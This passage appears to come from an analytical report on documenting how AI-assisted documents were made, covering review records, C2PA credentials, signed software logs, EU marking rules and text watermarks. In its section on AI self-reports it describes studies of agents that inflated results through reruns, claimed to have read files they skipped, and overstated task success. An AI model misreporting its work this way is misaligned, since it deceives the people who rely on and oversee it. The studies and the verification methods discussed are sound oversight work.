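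It is also not enough to check that the cited cases exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony, which a lawyer then used in the appeal. Someone had to read the trial record to catch that.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. The case illustrates why the Commission does not accept a policy as evidence of review.

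### Facts that make a claim of review informative

A reviewer can judge a claim of review much better with six facts about it. Suppose five of the battery report's 10 errors are among the 80 claims based on measurements, and the other five are among the 20 references and comparisons with standards. The company could report:

| Fact | Entry for the battery report |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed it | The engineer who ran the tests |
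| Competence | Trained in battery testing, but unfamiliar with the cited standards |
| What she compared with what | 80 claims with the sensor logs and test records; the other 20 with nothing |
| Time spent | 11 hours |
| Errors found | Four, all corrected |
| Last change after the review | None |

If the engineer caught 80 per cent of the errors in the 80 claims she checked, one error remains among them and five among the 20 she didn't check. The whole report then has an error rate of 6 per cent, and a board that knew only this average would check everything. The company's table shows the board that it should check only the 20 unchecked claims.

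The time spent on a document can rule out a careful review but can't prove one, because an engineer who reports 11 hours may have left the file open while she did something else.

The number of errors a checker finds is hard to interpret without knowing what share they usually catch. If someone finds two errors and usually catches 80 per cent, there is probably about half an error left on average. If they usually catch 20 per cent, about eight are left. The company can estimate this catch rate by planting known errors in a draft, and could do the same for an AI checker.

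It can also have two people check the same draft separately and see how much their findings overlap. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds five, and four are on both lists. The second person found half the errors on the first person's list, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 10. Between them they found nine, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if some errors are so obvious that both people find them, or so well hidden that neither does.

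The company can record the final version's hash value at sign-off, so that the board can tell whether anyone changed the file afterwards.

Some disclosure forms cover part of this but accept very short answers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes an AI-use checklist with questions about whether a person reviewed each output and who provided the oversight. For Claude's contributions, the answer is that all the code and text used in the project "was reviewed and approved by the authors". Readers learn who is responsible, but not what the authors checked the work against or whether they found any errors. A recent change to Florida's court rules is more specific. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, filings there must verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited".

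Under the plan for the study *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician fills in a form for every AI-generated discharge document. The form covers seven categories of error, including omissions, contradictions and statements with no support in the source documents.

### The cost of keeping a record

Recording a review takes time, but it can save the reader more. If the engineer spends 15 seconds per claim noting which log line she used and what she found, 100 claims will take her an extra 25 minutes.

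Suppose the board has no record of the review and thinks the company is equally likely to have done a careful review, which leaves two errors, or a skim, which leaves eight. The board expects five errors, so it loses 1,000 minutes whether it checks everything or nothing. If it knows which review took place, it can skip its checks after a careful review and lose 400 minutes on average, or check everything after a skim and lose 1,000. The average loss falls to 700 minutes, so 25 minutes of work by the company saves the board 300 minutes. But the company doesn't share in that benefit, so it has little reason to keep such a record unless the board requires it.

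A publisher with hundreds of short, low-stakes articles has less reason to document every review, because filling in a form for each article could take more time than preventing the errors is worth. The Code's drafters asked for review policies proportionate to a publisher's size and resources, and their decision not to require a record of every review is easier to defend for such articles than for a safety report. A publisher can also document a sample. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a standard form to assess 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, or 4.7 per cent, and rated how much harm each error could do.

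To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of its tool's claims are wrong, the battery company has to check a random sample of 59 claims and find no errors. To be as confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, it would have to check 299 and again find none. It would have to repeat the check after changing the model or the kind of document.

Detailed records can affect how people work. An engineer who expects her manager to count her minutes may leave the file open longer, and one who fears blame for a bad draft may correct errors without listing them. The company can reduce both problems by using the record to judge the tool and the document instead of the engineer. It can also require her to enter the matching line of the log before she can mark a claim as checked, so that checking produces most of the record.

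## Who vouches for the provenance record

A record of a careful review helps the board only if the record is true. Every provenance record is a kind of testimony, in which a person or program reports how the document was made, and the report can be wrong. In the battery example, the statement that the pack passed its vibration test has a likelihood ratio of 49 only if the model had the engineers' records. If the board sees a 10 per cent chance that the company is wrong about having supplied those records, the ratio falls to about 9, and at 30 per cent it falls to about 3.

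| Source of the record | Who could falsify it | Who would have a reason to | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's declaration | The author or the company | Anyone who expects closer scrutiny after admitting AI use | Saved conversations, bills for AI services, invented references |
| The AI system's own account | The model, or anyone who edits its answer | Nobody needs a reason, since training can favour reports of success | The log of what it did |
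| An automatic log | Whoever runs the software, or an agent with access to the log file | A company whose process was worse than it stated | A copy or hash value held by somebody else |
| An attestation by a separate party | That party, or a thief with its signing key | A party that depends on the company's fees | A second party, or a repeat of the step |

### What authors declare

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, found that about 70 per cent of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI use, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgments. The rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by the first quarter of 2025, when they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

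The 40 to 1 figure is rough. He and Bu estimated AI use from word patterns across large groups of papers, a method that can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for a model's writing. They could not tell whether a model had polished the text or written it. They also divided an estimated proportion of AI content by a proportion of papers, which are different quantities. Detectors that judge single papers have problems too. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used one that flagged 11.2 per cent of articles in a medical journal by March 2025. The detector flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. In the rest, the AI use may have been too light to reach the detector's threshold, or the detector may have missed it.

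Authors disclose AI use more often when somebody asks. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 7.0 per cent of sampled 2025 articles from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration, compared with 1.4 per cent at IEEE and none at the American Chemical Society. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40 per cent of papers accepted at one computer science conference with a disclosure policy and 64 per cent of papers submitted to another. The researchers surveyed for that paper consistently expected authors to state that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98 per cent of disclosures at the first conference and 77 per cent at the second did not include such a statement.

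Authors also choose what to disclose. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a small sample in which around 80 per cent of disclosures were for proofreading and editing, and about 3.5 per cent for generating text. This gap probably reflects what colleagues will accept. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90 per cent found AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions, while text generation was more contested. He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, and others because they fear harsher review.

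AI use often goes undisclosed outside science too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles and found that about 9 per cent were at least partly AI-generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 per cent of the authors had not disclosed AI use. This mattered to readers because flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims.

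A reviewer should therefore infer little from a missing disclosure. If only one AI user in 40 discloses it, a missing disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 0.975 for AI use, which is about a tenth of a deciban of evidence against it. If seven in 10 would disclose it, the ratio is 0.3, or about five decibans against. A board that asks directly about AI use on its application form makes a missing disclosure much more informative, and makes it harder for an applicant to claim ignorance later.

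### What AI systems report about their own work

A company could ask the model itself to describe how it wrote the report. A test published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 shows the danger of this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable's brought no improvement.

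Both models' write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Fable's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own at all. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", since the models described real mechanisms in detail but didn't say that these did little or already existed. Reporting only the battery company's five best runs out of 12 would mislead the board in the same way.

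Epoch AI's test covers few models and a single research problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of misreporting across 12 models. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or a billing service's code, and state what they had covered, then compared each statement with the transcript. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen one line that appeared nowhere else. Under this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

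Agents claimed to have read every file in 52.8 per cent of the runs in which they had not. At that rate, the claim is weak evidence, because even if agents made it in every complete run, it would be only about 1.9 times as likely after a complete run as after an incomplete one. An AI judge sorted the agents' final statements and may have misread some. Agents that made the claim falsely missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

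Errors are also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3 per cent of these overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent told a user that its change "ensures tables exist" in a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every instruction to create a table because each began with a comment.

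None of this requires an intention to deceive, and neither Smyth and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues try to establish one. For a reviewer, the model's account is useful mainly as a list of claims to compare with the log.

### Logs

An account and a log are easy to confuse when both arrive in the same folder. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log, which lists the tool calls it carried out. The software around the model writes the log as each call takes place. That is why Epoch AI could find the reruns and Smyth and colleagues could count the unread files.

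Programs can do some of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and searches the log for support for each one. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

The battery company controls its own logs and could edit them. As a safeguard, each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that an edited entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. An administrator could still recalculate the whole chain. To reveal this, the company can send the latest hash to somebody outside, such as the board, at the end of each day. Rewriting earlier entries would then produce a different hash from the one the board holds.

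An unaltered log can still be incomplete. For example, a perfect log of Deloitte's approved tools would not have covered the work on citations. A log can also show that the software opened a file without showing that the model processed the relevant parts. To use a log well, the board needs the company to state which tools the log covers and whether staff could have used others.

### Signed records in software

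Software developers have gone furthest in building records that do not depend on the author's word. A program may pass through several machines between the source code and the user, and an attacker who alters it at any point can reach everyone who installs it. The open framework in-toto requires a signed record of each step. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs an attestation containing the hashes of those files. The user's software then checks the signatures and confirms that the files did not change between steps.

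SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for how far users can trust a record of how a developer built a program. At build level 1, a record exists, but the developer could easily have forged it. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also stops builds from interfering with each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps the developer controls, so a developer would have to break into the service to forge the record. The levels don't cover the quality of the code.

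The battery company could adopt most of this. The test rig would sign the hash of the sensor log, and the drafting service would sign the hashes of the files it gave the model and of the draft it got back. The engineer would sign the version she checked, and the head of testing would sign the final one. The board could then confirm that the log the model received was the one the rig produced. An ordinary disclosure form is like a level 1 record, since the company could write anything in it. A record signed by the AI provider would be closer to level 2. Content Credentials use similar signatures for media and documents.

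Other parts carry over less well. Someone else can often repeat a software build and get an identical file, but a model may word a draft differently each time. An engineer can also retype a paragraph from a chatbot on her phone, and the drafting service would record only typing. Her signature on the review step would not show that she had read the draft, so the board would still want a matching log line for each claim.

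### AI tags in the Linux kernel

Developers' records of AI assistance are far less rigorous than their build records. Early in 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July they shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* had argued that naming models gave companies free advertising "while adding little or no useful information". This argument is more persuasive for a short piece of code, which a maintainer can read and test before accepting, than for a 20-page report whose reader did not see the lab work.

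The shorter tag did not last either, and the developers withdrew it in October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of 18,533 changes to one version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), which found declared AI use in 30 per cent of recent fixes to older kernel code, lists the policy's short duration among the limitations of that figure.

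Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a news report saying this information should go in the cover letter to reviewers instead of the permanent change history. A cover letter is enough for the person deciding whether to accept the code. LPAR objects that when serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether they came from AI-generated code. The battery board would have the same difficulty if it discarded the company's disclosure after approving the pack.

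Other projects' tags are no easier to interpret:

- *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined one project in which half of the 2026 changes carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 changes.
- *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) looked at projects that give AI agents rules for describing changes. It found that 7.4 per cent forbid the agent to credit itself, and 3.5 per cent require it to.
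- *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes how Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, asks contributors who use an agent to mark their submission "for expedited processing". This gives them a reason to admit it.

Every contributor to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the work. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add that line, and the person who does is responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code.

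### Who vouches for the voucher?

A sceptic on the board could object that these records only move the problem, because if the battery report needs a provenance record, that record needs one too. The log depends on the administrator, the signature depends on whoever guards the key, and an outside auditor's statement depends on the auditor. The board will never reach a source that is beyond doubt, so it might as well decide at the start whether to trust the company.

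No source is beyond doubt, but a doubtful record is still evidence. Suppose the board wants to know whether the model had the engineers' measurements. The engineer's declaration has a likelihood ratio of 3, the AI provider's signed log has a ratio of 10, and a statement from an outside laboratory that ran the sensors has a ratio of 5. Starting from even odds, any one of these would raise the probability that the model had the measurements to between 75 and 91 per cent. If the three are independent, the board can multiply their ratios to get 150, which raises the probability to 99.3 per cent.

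Independence matters more than the number of records. Suppose that, if the company did not supply the measurements, there is a 5 per cent chance that it controls all the records and has falsified every one. Then no number of records can raise the combined ratio above 20, or the board's confidence above about 95 per cent. It therefore helps that the sources have different motives. The engineer wants the pack approved, the AI provider has no stake in the battery, and the laboratory gets its fee whether the pack passes or fails. A false account would need all three to go along with it or to make the same mistake. They could still make the same mistake honestly, for example by all relying on one mislabelled file.

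The board can also check the record directly instead of asking others to vouch for it. A few checks would give even a reductionist a reason for trust that does not rest on more testimony. Finding a single false link would justify distrusting the rest. If the company's record links 80 claims to log lines and 16 of the links are false, the board has a 68 per cent chance of finding a false one by checking five at random, and a 91 per cent chance by checking ten.

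To find out about tests the company ran but left out, the board needs a record from someone with no reason to hide them, such as the outside laboratory's own count of how many times it ran the test.

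## Signed metadata and what it records

Content Credentials are signed records for photographs, videos and documents, similar to those used in software development. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards organisation. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), credentials help people understand where a file came from, including whether a person or an AI system made it, and whether anyone has altered key information about it. More than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support the standard, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

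### How a Content Credential works

In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) sets out how software creates a credential. Suppose the battery company's drafting service follows the standard and exports the 20-page report as a PDF. The service would take these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might state that an AI system created the report at 2.30 p.m. on 2 November.
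2. It calculates a hash of the PDF, leaving out the part that will hold the credential, and adds the hash as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the credential to one exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have, and attaches a certificate identifying the holder of the key.
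5. If possible, it gets a time stamp from a separate service, as proof that the signature existed at that time.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and embeds this in the PDF or stores it as a separate file.

The board's software, called a validator, then recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if it also hasn't been changed since it was signed, and the certificate was in force at the time. Without a time stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A valid manifest is "trusted" if the validator also recognises the certificate, usually because the authority that issued it is on an approved list. Some validators let users add certificates they trust, which would suit a board that sees the same applicants every year.

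If the engineer edits the report in another program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest referring to the first. The PDF can therefore carry a history with a different signer for each step.

This history can have gaps. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends creating a manifest only at significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, so one manifest might cover an afternoon of revisions. A later signer can remove an earlier assertion if the new claim lists the removal. C2PA advises against replacing the entire history but accepts that a publisher may sometimes want to keep only its own publishing information.

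### What a valid signature proves

A valid credential on the battery report is strong evidence that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the report since. The hash may not cover some ordinary metadata, such as an unverified user name, so the author's name in the PDF's properties may be less protected than the text.

The signature does not show whether the assertions are true. C2PA's trust model covers only the signer's identity, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to believe what the signer states. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance data also "is not proof that the content is true". Their report comes from Microsoft, a co-founder and supporter of C2PA.

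C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Archivists would call most of this integrity. They would also want to establish the document's identity, and a credential helps with that by recording the signer, the date and any earlier versions. It is less helpful for judging reliability, which depends on how the company made the document.

The board should also check who signed the metadata. C2PA's own list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software signers, so the report's certificate may identify the drafting service rather than the battery company. The service's signature is good evidence that the service produced the file, but it doesn't show that the head of testing approved it. If the company signs with its own key, it takes responsibility for the record, but the board still has to rely on the company's statement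 about which model it used.

An optional field can state where an assertion came from, for example that a person typed it in or that a remote service supplied it. The board should treat typed-in assertions like any other declaration by the author.

### Fields that describe AI use

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) explains how to record AI use under version 2.4 of the specification. Every standard manifest must include an action recording how the file began, either "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. If an AI system created the file, the entry must give the time, the software used and a digital source type. The digital source type is a code from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media.

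| Digital source type | When it would fit the battery report |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model drafts the whole report from instructions |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model corrects or adds to an engineer's draft |
| compositeSynthetic | An engineer combines several elements, including an AI-generated diagram |
| humanEdits | An engineer edits the model's draft |

The second code covers both a corrected comma and a rewritten conclusion. Developers may also apply the codes inconsistently. C2PA's own examples use the first code for one AI change to an existing file and the second code for another.

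Software can record which parts of a document the AI system changed. In a tagged PDF, which contains a machine-readable outline of its headings and paragraphs, a marked region might run from the third to the fifth paragraph of the first section. In an untagged PDF, the software can give a page number and the corners of a rectangle. C2PA recommends marking regions where possible but does not require it, because some editing tools cannot record them precisely.

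Marked regions would help the board if engineers had written most of the report and a model had added a few paragraphs. But in the running example the model drafted everything, so the marked region would cover all 20 pages and would not distinguish the 80 claims based on measurements from the 20 that had no data.

The credential can also list what the user gave the model, including instructions, reference files and settings. For the battery report, it could contain the engineer's prompt and a hash of each test log. The board could then ask for the logs and confirm that the model received the same ones. It would also see that the list included no standards or earlier papers, which is a good reason to check the report's claims about them.

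Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, so C2PA tells developers to get the writer's consent before including them. Many inputs will have no credential of their own. A validator accepts these but marks their origin as unknown.

Version 2.4 also has an ai-disclosure assertion, which C2PA promotes as going "well beyond a binary" label. It can record the model's type, name and identifier, the scientific field of the content, and the level of human oversight. Only the model's type is required. One of C2PA's examples gives the type as "diffusion", a broad family of models that mostly make images. The board could not look up an error rate from an entry that general.

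### Three levels of human oversight

The specification gives the oversight field, humanOversightLevel, three values. Google (2026) lists them in its code for reading and writing version 2.4 credentials. Google describes the field only as the "degree of human intervention", so the table gives the ordinary meaning of each value.

| Value | Ordinary meaning | Does it record a check against sources? |
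|---|---|---|
| fully_autonomous | The system worked without a person's intervention | No |
| prompt_guided | A person told the system what to produce | No |
| human_validated | A person approved or confirmed the output | Not necessarily |

Only "human_validated" could refer to a check against sources, but it doesn't require one. The company could use it for both of the reviews compared earlier, the careful one that left two errors in the draft and the skim that left eight. The field can't record the details that would distinguish them, such as which claims somebody checked and against what.

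The drafting service signs its record when it exports the report, before the engineer has checked anything, so "prompt_guided" is accurate at that point. To record a later check in the credential, the engineer would need another program to add a second manifest, and that program would probably have to include her account of the check without verifying it.

The field would be more useful if the company wrote separate disclosures for different parts of the report. If the 20 unsupported claims were in their own paragraphs, the company could mark those paragraphs as "prompt_guided" and the rest as "human_validated", so the board would know which ones to check.

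C2PA also allows organisations to add their own types of assertion. The board could design one that gives the matching log line for each claim and the name of the person who compared the two. Ordinary validators could confirm that nobody had altered this assertion, though they might not be able to display it. The board would still have to trace a few of the links itself to see whether they were correct.

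### A credential for the battery report

Suppose the drafting service and the company fill in all the standard fields. The first manifest would record that the service created the report from the engineer's prompt and the test logs, and the second that the engineer opened and edited it. This would answer some of the board's questions:

| Kind of fact | What the credential could record | What the board would still need to ask |
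|---|---|---|
| Tool | The service and its version, the model's name and identifier, and the files the model received | Which claims have a source in those files |
| Stage | The model created the report and the engineer edited it | Whether a model also planned the tests or chose which results to report |
| Extent | The parts that the model wrote or changed | Which of those parts matter to the decision |
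| Human checking | One of the three oversight values | Who checked which claims, and against what |

If the service records only the minimum (the time, software, source type and hash), a report drafted from the logs and one written from memory would have almost identical credentials. At the invented error rates used earlier, the first report would contain about six errors and the second about 65. A list of inputs would distinguish them, but including it in the credential is optional.

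The list also documents part of the procedure, which makes the credential useful as evidence of reliability, especially if the drafting service signed it.

### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text. People must be able to detect that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

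This duty would fall on the company that supplies the drafting service, not on the battery company. Article 50(4) places a separate duty on organisations that publish AI text.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, finished in June 2026, requires signatory providers to use signed metadata together with a watermark in PDFs and other formats that support metadata. The Code does not name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria.

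The Code requires very little information in the metadata:

| Information | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated | Required |
| A digital signature, and a time stamp if the system has a clock | Required |
| The names of the AI system and its provider, and when the system generated or changed the content | Encouraged |
| The type of operation the system performed on manipulated content | Encouraged |
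| The model's identifier and version number | Permitted |
| The sources the model had, and any human check | Not listed |

The encouraged and permitted items come from Measure 1.3, which is optional because Article 50(2) requires marks that let people detect AI content, but not a history of how it was made. The Code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take to comply, and "encouraged" or "may" for those the law does not require. The drafters also ask signatories to leave privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the richer metadata, and acknowledge that metadata standards need further work before they can provide richer information.

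A provider can therefore meet the Code's metadata requirement with a signed statement that AI generated the content. That would be of little use to a board whose applicants nearly all use AI. Even a provider that follows Measure 1.3 might give less detail than the board wants, because the Code recommends combining several operations into a single marker to limit complexity. A system that analysed the test data and then rewrote the engineer's conclusions could record both under one marker.

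The Code does more to help reviewers confirm that a mark is there. Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks, free in most cases, and let users download a signed result. The result must include the time and a hash of the content, so the board could file it with the report as evidence of what it checked.

### Lost credentials and plain text

Credentials are easy to lose. C2PA warns in its implementation guidance that platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt metadata. Social media sites often do this when they resize an image. If an engineer copied the model's draft into a new document, the board could receive the text without its credential.

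A missing credential, like a missing disclosure, is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI. Even if every drafting service attached a credential, but 60 per cent of AI-drafted reports lost theirs before reaching the reader, a reader who started with a 50 per cent estimate of AI use should still put it at about 38 per cent after finding no credential.

The Code requires signatories to make best efforts to keep existing metadata when their systems transform a file, and to prohibit users from deliberately removing it. The Code acknowledges that these measures can't guarantee what happens further downstream.

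People disagree about whether plain text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an e-mail, can carry a credential. According to the Code, "free-form text cannot transport metadata", so a watermark is enough there. But C2PA extended its manifests to plain text documents in version 2.3. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that the method hides the manifest in a string of invisible characters called variation selectors. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so software can convert any file into them and back.

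Constable and Hadley wrote for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers. They object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules, though they think the method is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other embedding is feasible. The hidden characters can survive copying and pasting, but a program that cleans up unusual characters would delete them. A PDF is the better choice for an important report.

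### Weak signers and false signals

Signers also differ in how well they protect their keys and software. Young and colleagues argue that an ordinary offline device can't produce high-confidence records, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software that signs them. They want secure hardware in cameras and recorders, and tools that show readers how secure the signer was. Since version 2.3, certificates can reflect how secure the environment was when the software created and signed the record. The board could therefore give more weight to a record signed on the AI provider's servers than to one signed on an engineer's laptop.

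They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. For example, a rival of the battery company could have an AI tool change one comma in a report that engineers had written, then circulate it with a valid credential stating that AI had modified it. The credential would be accurate, but readers who saw only an "AI modified" label might distrust the whole report. Young and colleagues recommend that tools show where in a file the edits were made.

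Their main technical proposal is to combine a securely signed record with a watermark that contains an identifier. If someone strips out the metadata, software can use the identifier to retrieve a stored copy of the record. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat even this combination. Their analysis covers images, audio and video. They consider the tools for text less mature, with signed metadata limited to formats such as Office documents and PDFs.

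Golaszewski and ten co-authors are more critical in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). They call C2PA a promising idea but conclude that people should not yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. An application to sell a battery that could catch fire also seems to be a high-stakes use.

### The case for credentials

C2PA has answers to several of these objections. One of its guiding principles is that its specifications should not make "value judgments" about provenance data, so it is unfair to criticise a credential for failing to certify that a report is correct. A reader can use the signer's identity together with other evidence, as with any signed document. C2PA (2025) also says it chose established standards over new ones wherever it could, including a widely used certificate format. That makes basic cryptographic mistakes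 less likely, although people can still combine sound parts badly.

C2PA's guidance describes how a publisher can store a copy of the manifest in a repository in case a file loses its metadata. Software can then find the copy through a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the content that stays similar after small changes. The stored copy can also expose a swapped manifest. In C2PA's example, someone replaces the manifest of an old video of civil unrest and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches the repository, finds the original manifest with an earlier time stamp and rejects the story. Fingerprints can match the wrong file, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

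This works well for a famous photograph that has passed through several websites. The battery report may never be in a repository, but the board sets the rules for applicants, so it has a simpler option. It can require the original PDF with its credential and the optional list of inputs, and send back any report that arrives without them. An editor who finds the same text pasted into an email has no signature to check and would have to ask the sender for the original file.

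## Text watermarks and what they can show

An editor without a signed file may still be able to test pasted text for a watermark. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the right key can detect. Because the pattern is in the wording, copying the text into another document preserves it.

### How a key settles the choice of words

The software around a language model normally uses a random number to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. To add a watermark, the software replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The choice still looks random, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the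 words fit the calculated numbers better than chance would explain.

Anthropic compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same, but anyone who knows pi and sees the list of moves can work out where they came from.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed the approach in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He explained his selection rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token, the model supplies a probability p. A function that looks random to anyone without the key turns the candidate and the few tokens before it into a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

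r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability p of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers r = 0.70 and r = 0.80. The software calculates r^(1/p) for each word and writes the word with the highest value. Here the values are 0.70^(1/0.6) = 0.55 and 0.80^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so it writes "grey". After other words the numbers would differ, and the software would choose "overcast" 60 per cent of the time, as it would without a watermark. This works because −ln r behaves like a random waiting time that averages 1, and raising r to the power 1/p multiplies the wait by 1/p. The word with the highest value has the shortest wait, and each word has the shortest wait with probability p.

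The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up

score = sum of ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))

Here "grey" adds 1.61 to the score. A token chosen without the key adds 1 on average, and marked text scores higher because the rule favours large values of r.

### Why length and freedom of choice matter

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) worked out how the score behaves, and *TextSeal* (2026) uses the same results. Without a watermark, a text of T tokens scores T on average and follows a known distribution, so the detector can calculate how often unmarked text would reach any given score. With a watermark, the average score is at least

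T + 0.645 × entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and a text's entropy is the sum across all its tokens. A choice between two equally likely words contributes 0.69. Aaronson gives "The ball rolls down the" as an example of a nearly certain choice, where the model assigns "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent. If "hill" has 99 per cent and one other word has the rest, the choice contributes only 0.06.

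The formula gives these results for texts of different lengths:

| Tokens | Average entropy per token | Average score, unmarked | Average score, marked (at least) | Chance that unmarked text reaches the marked average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 66 | 1 in 59 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 200 | 264 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 200 | 213 | 1 in 6 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5,322 | 1 in 256,000 |

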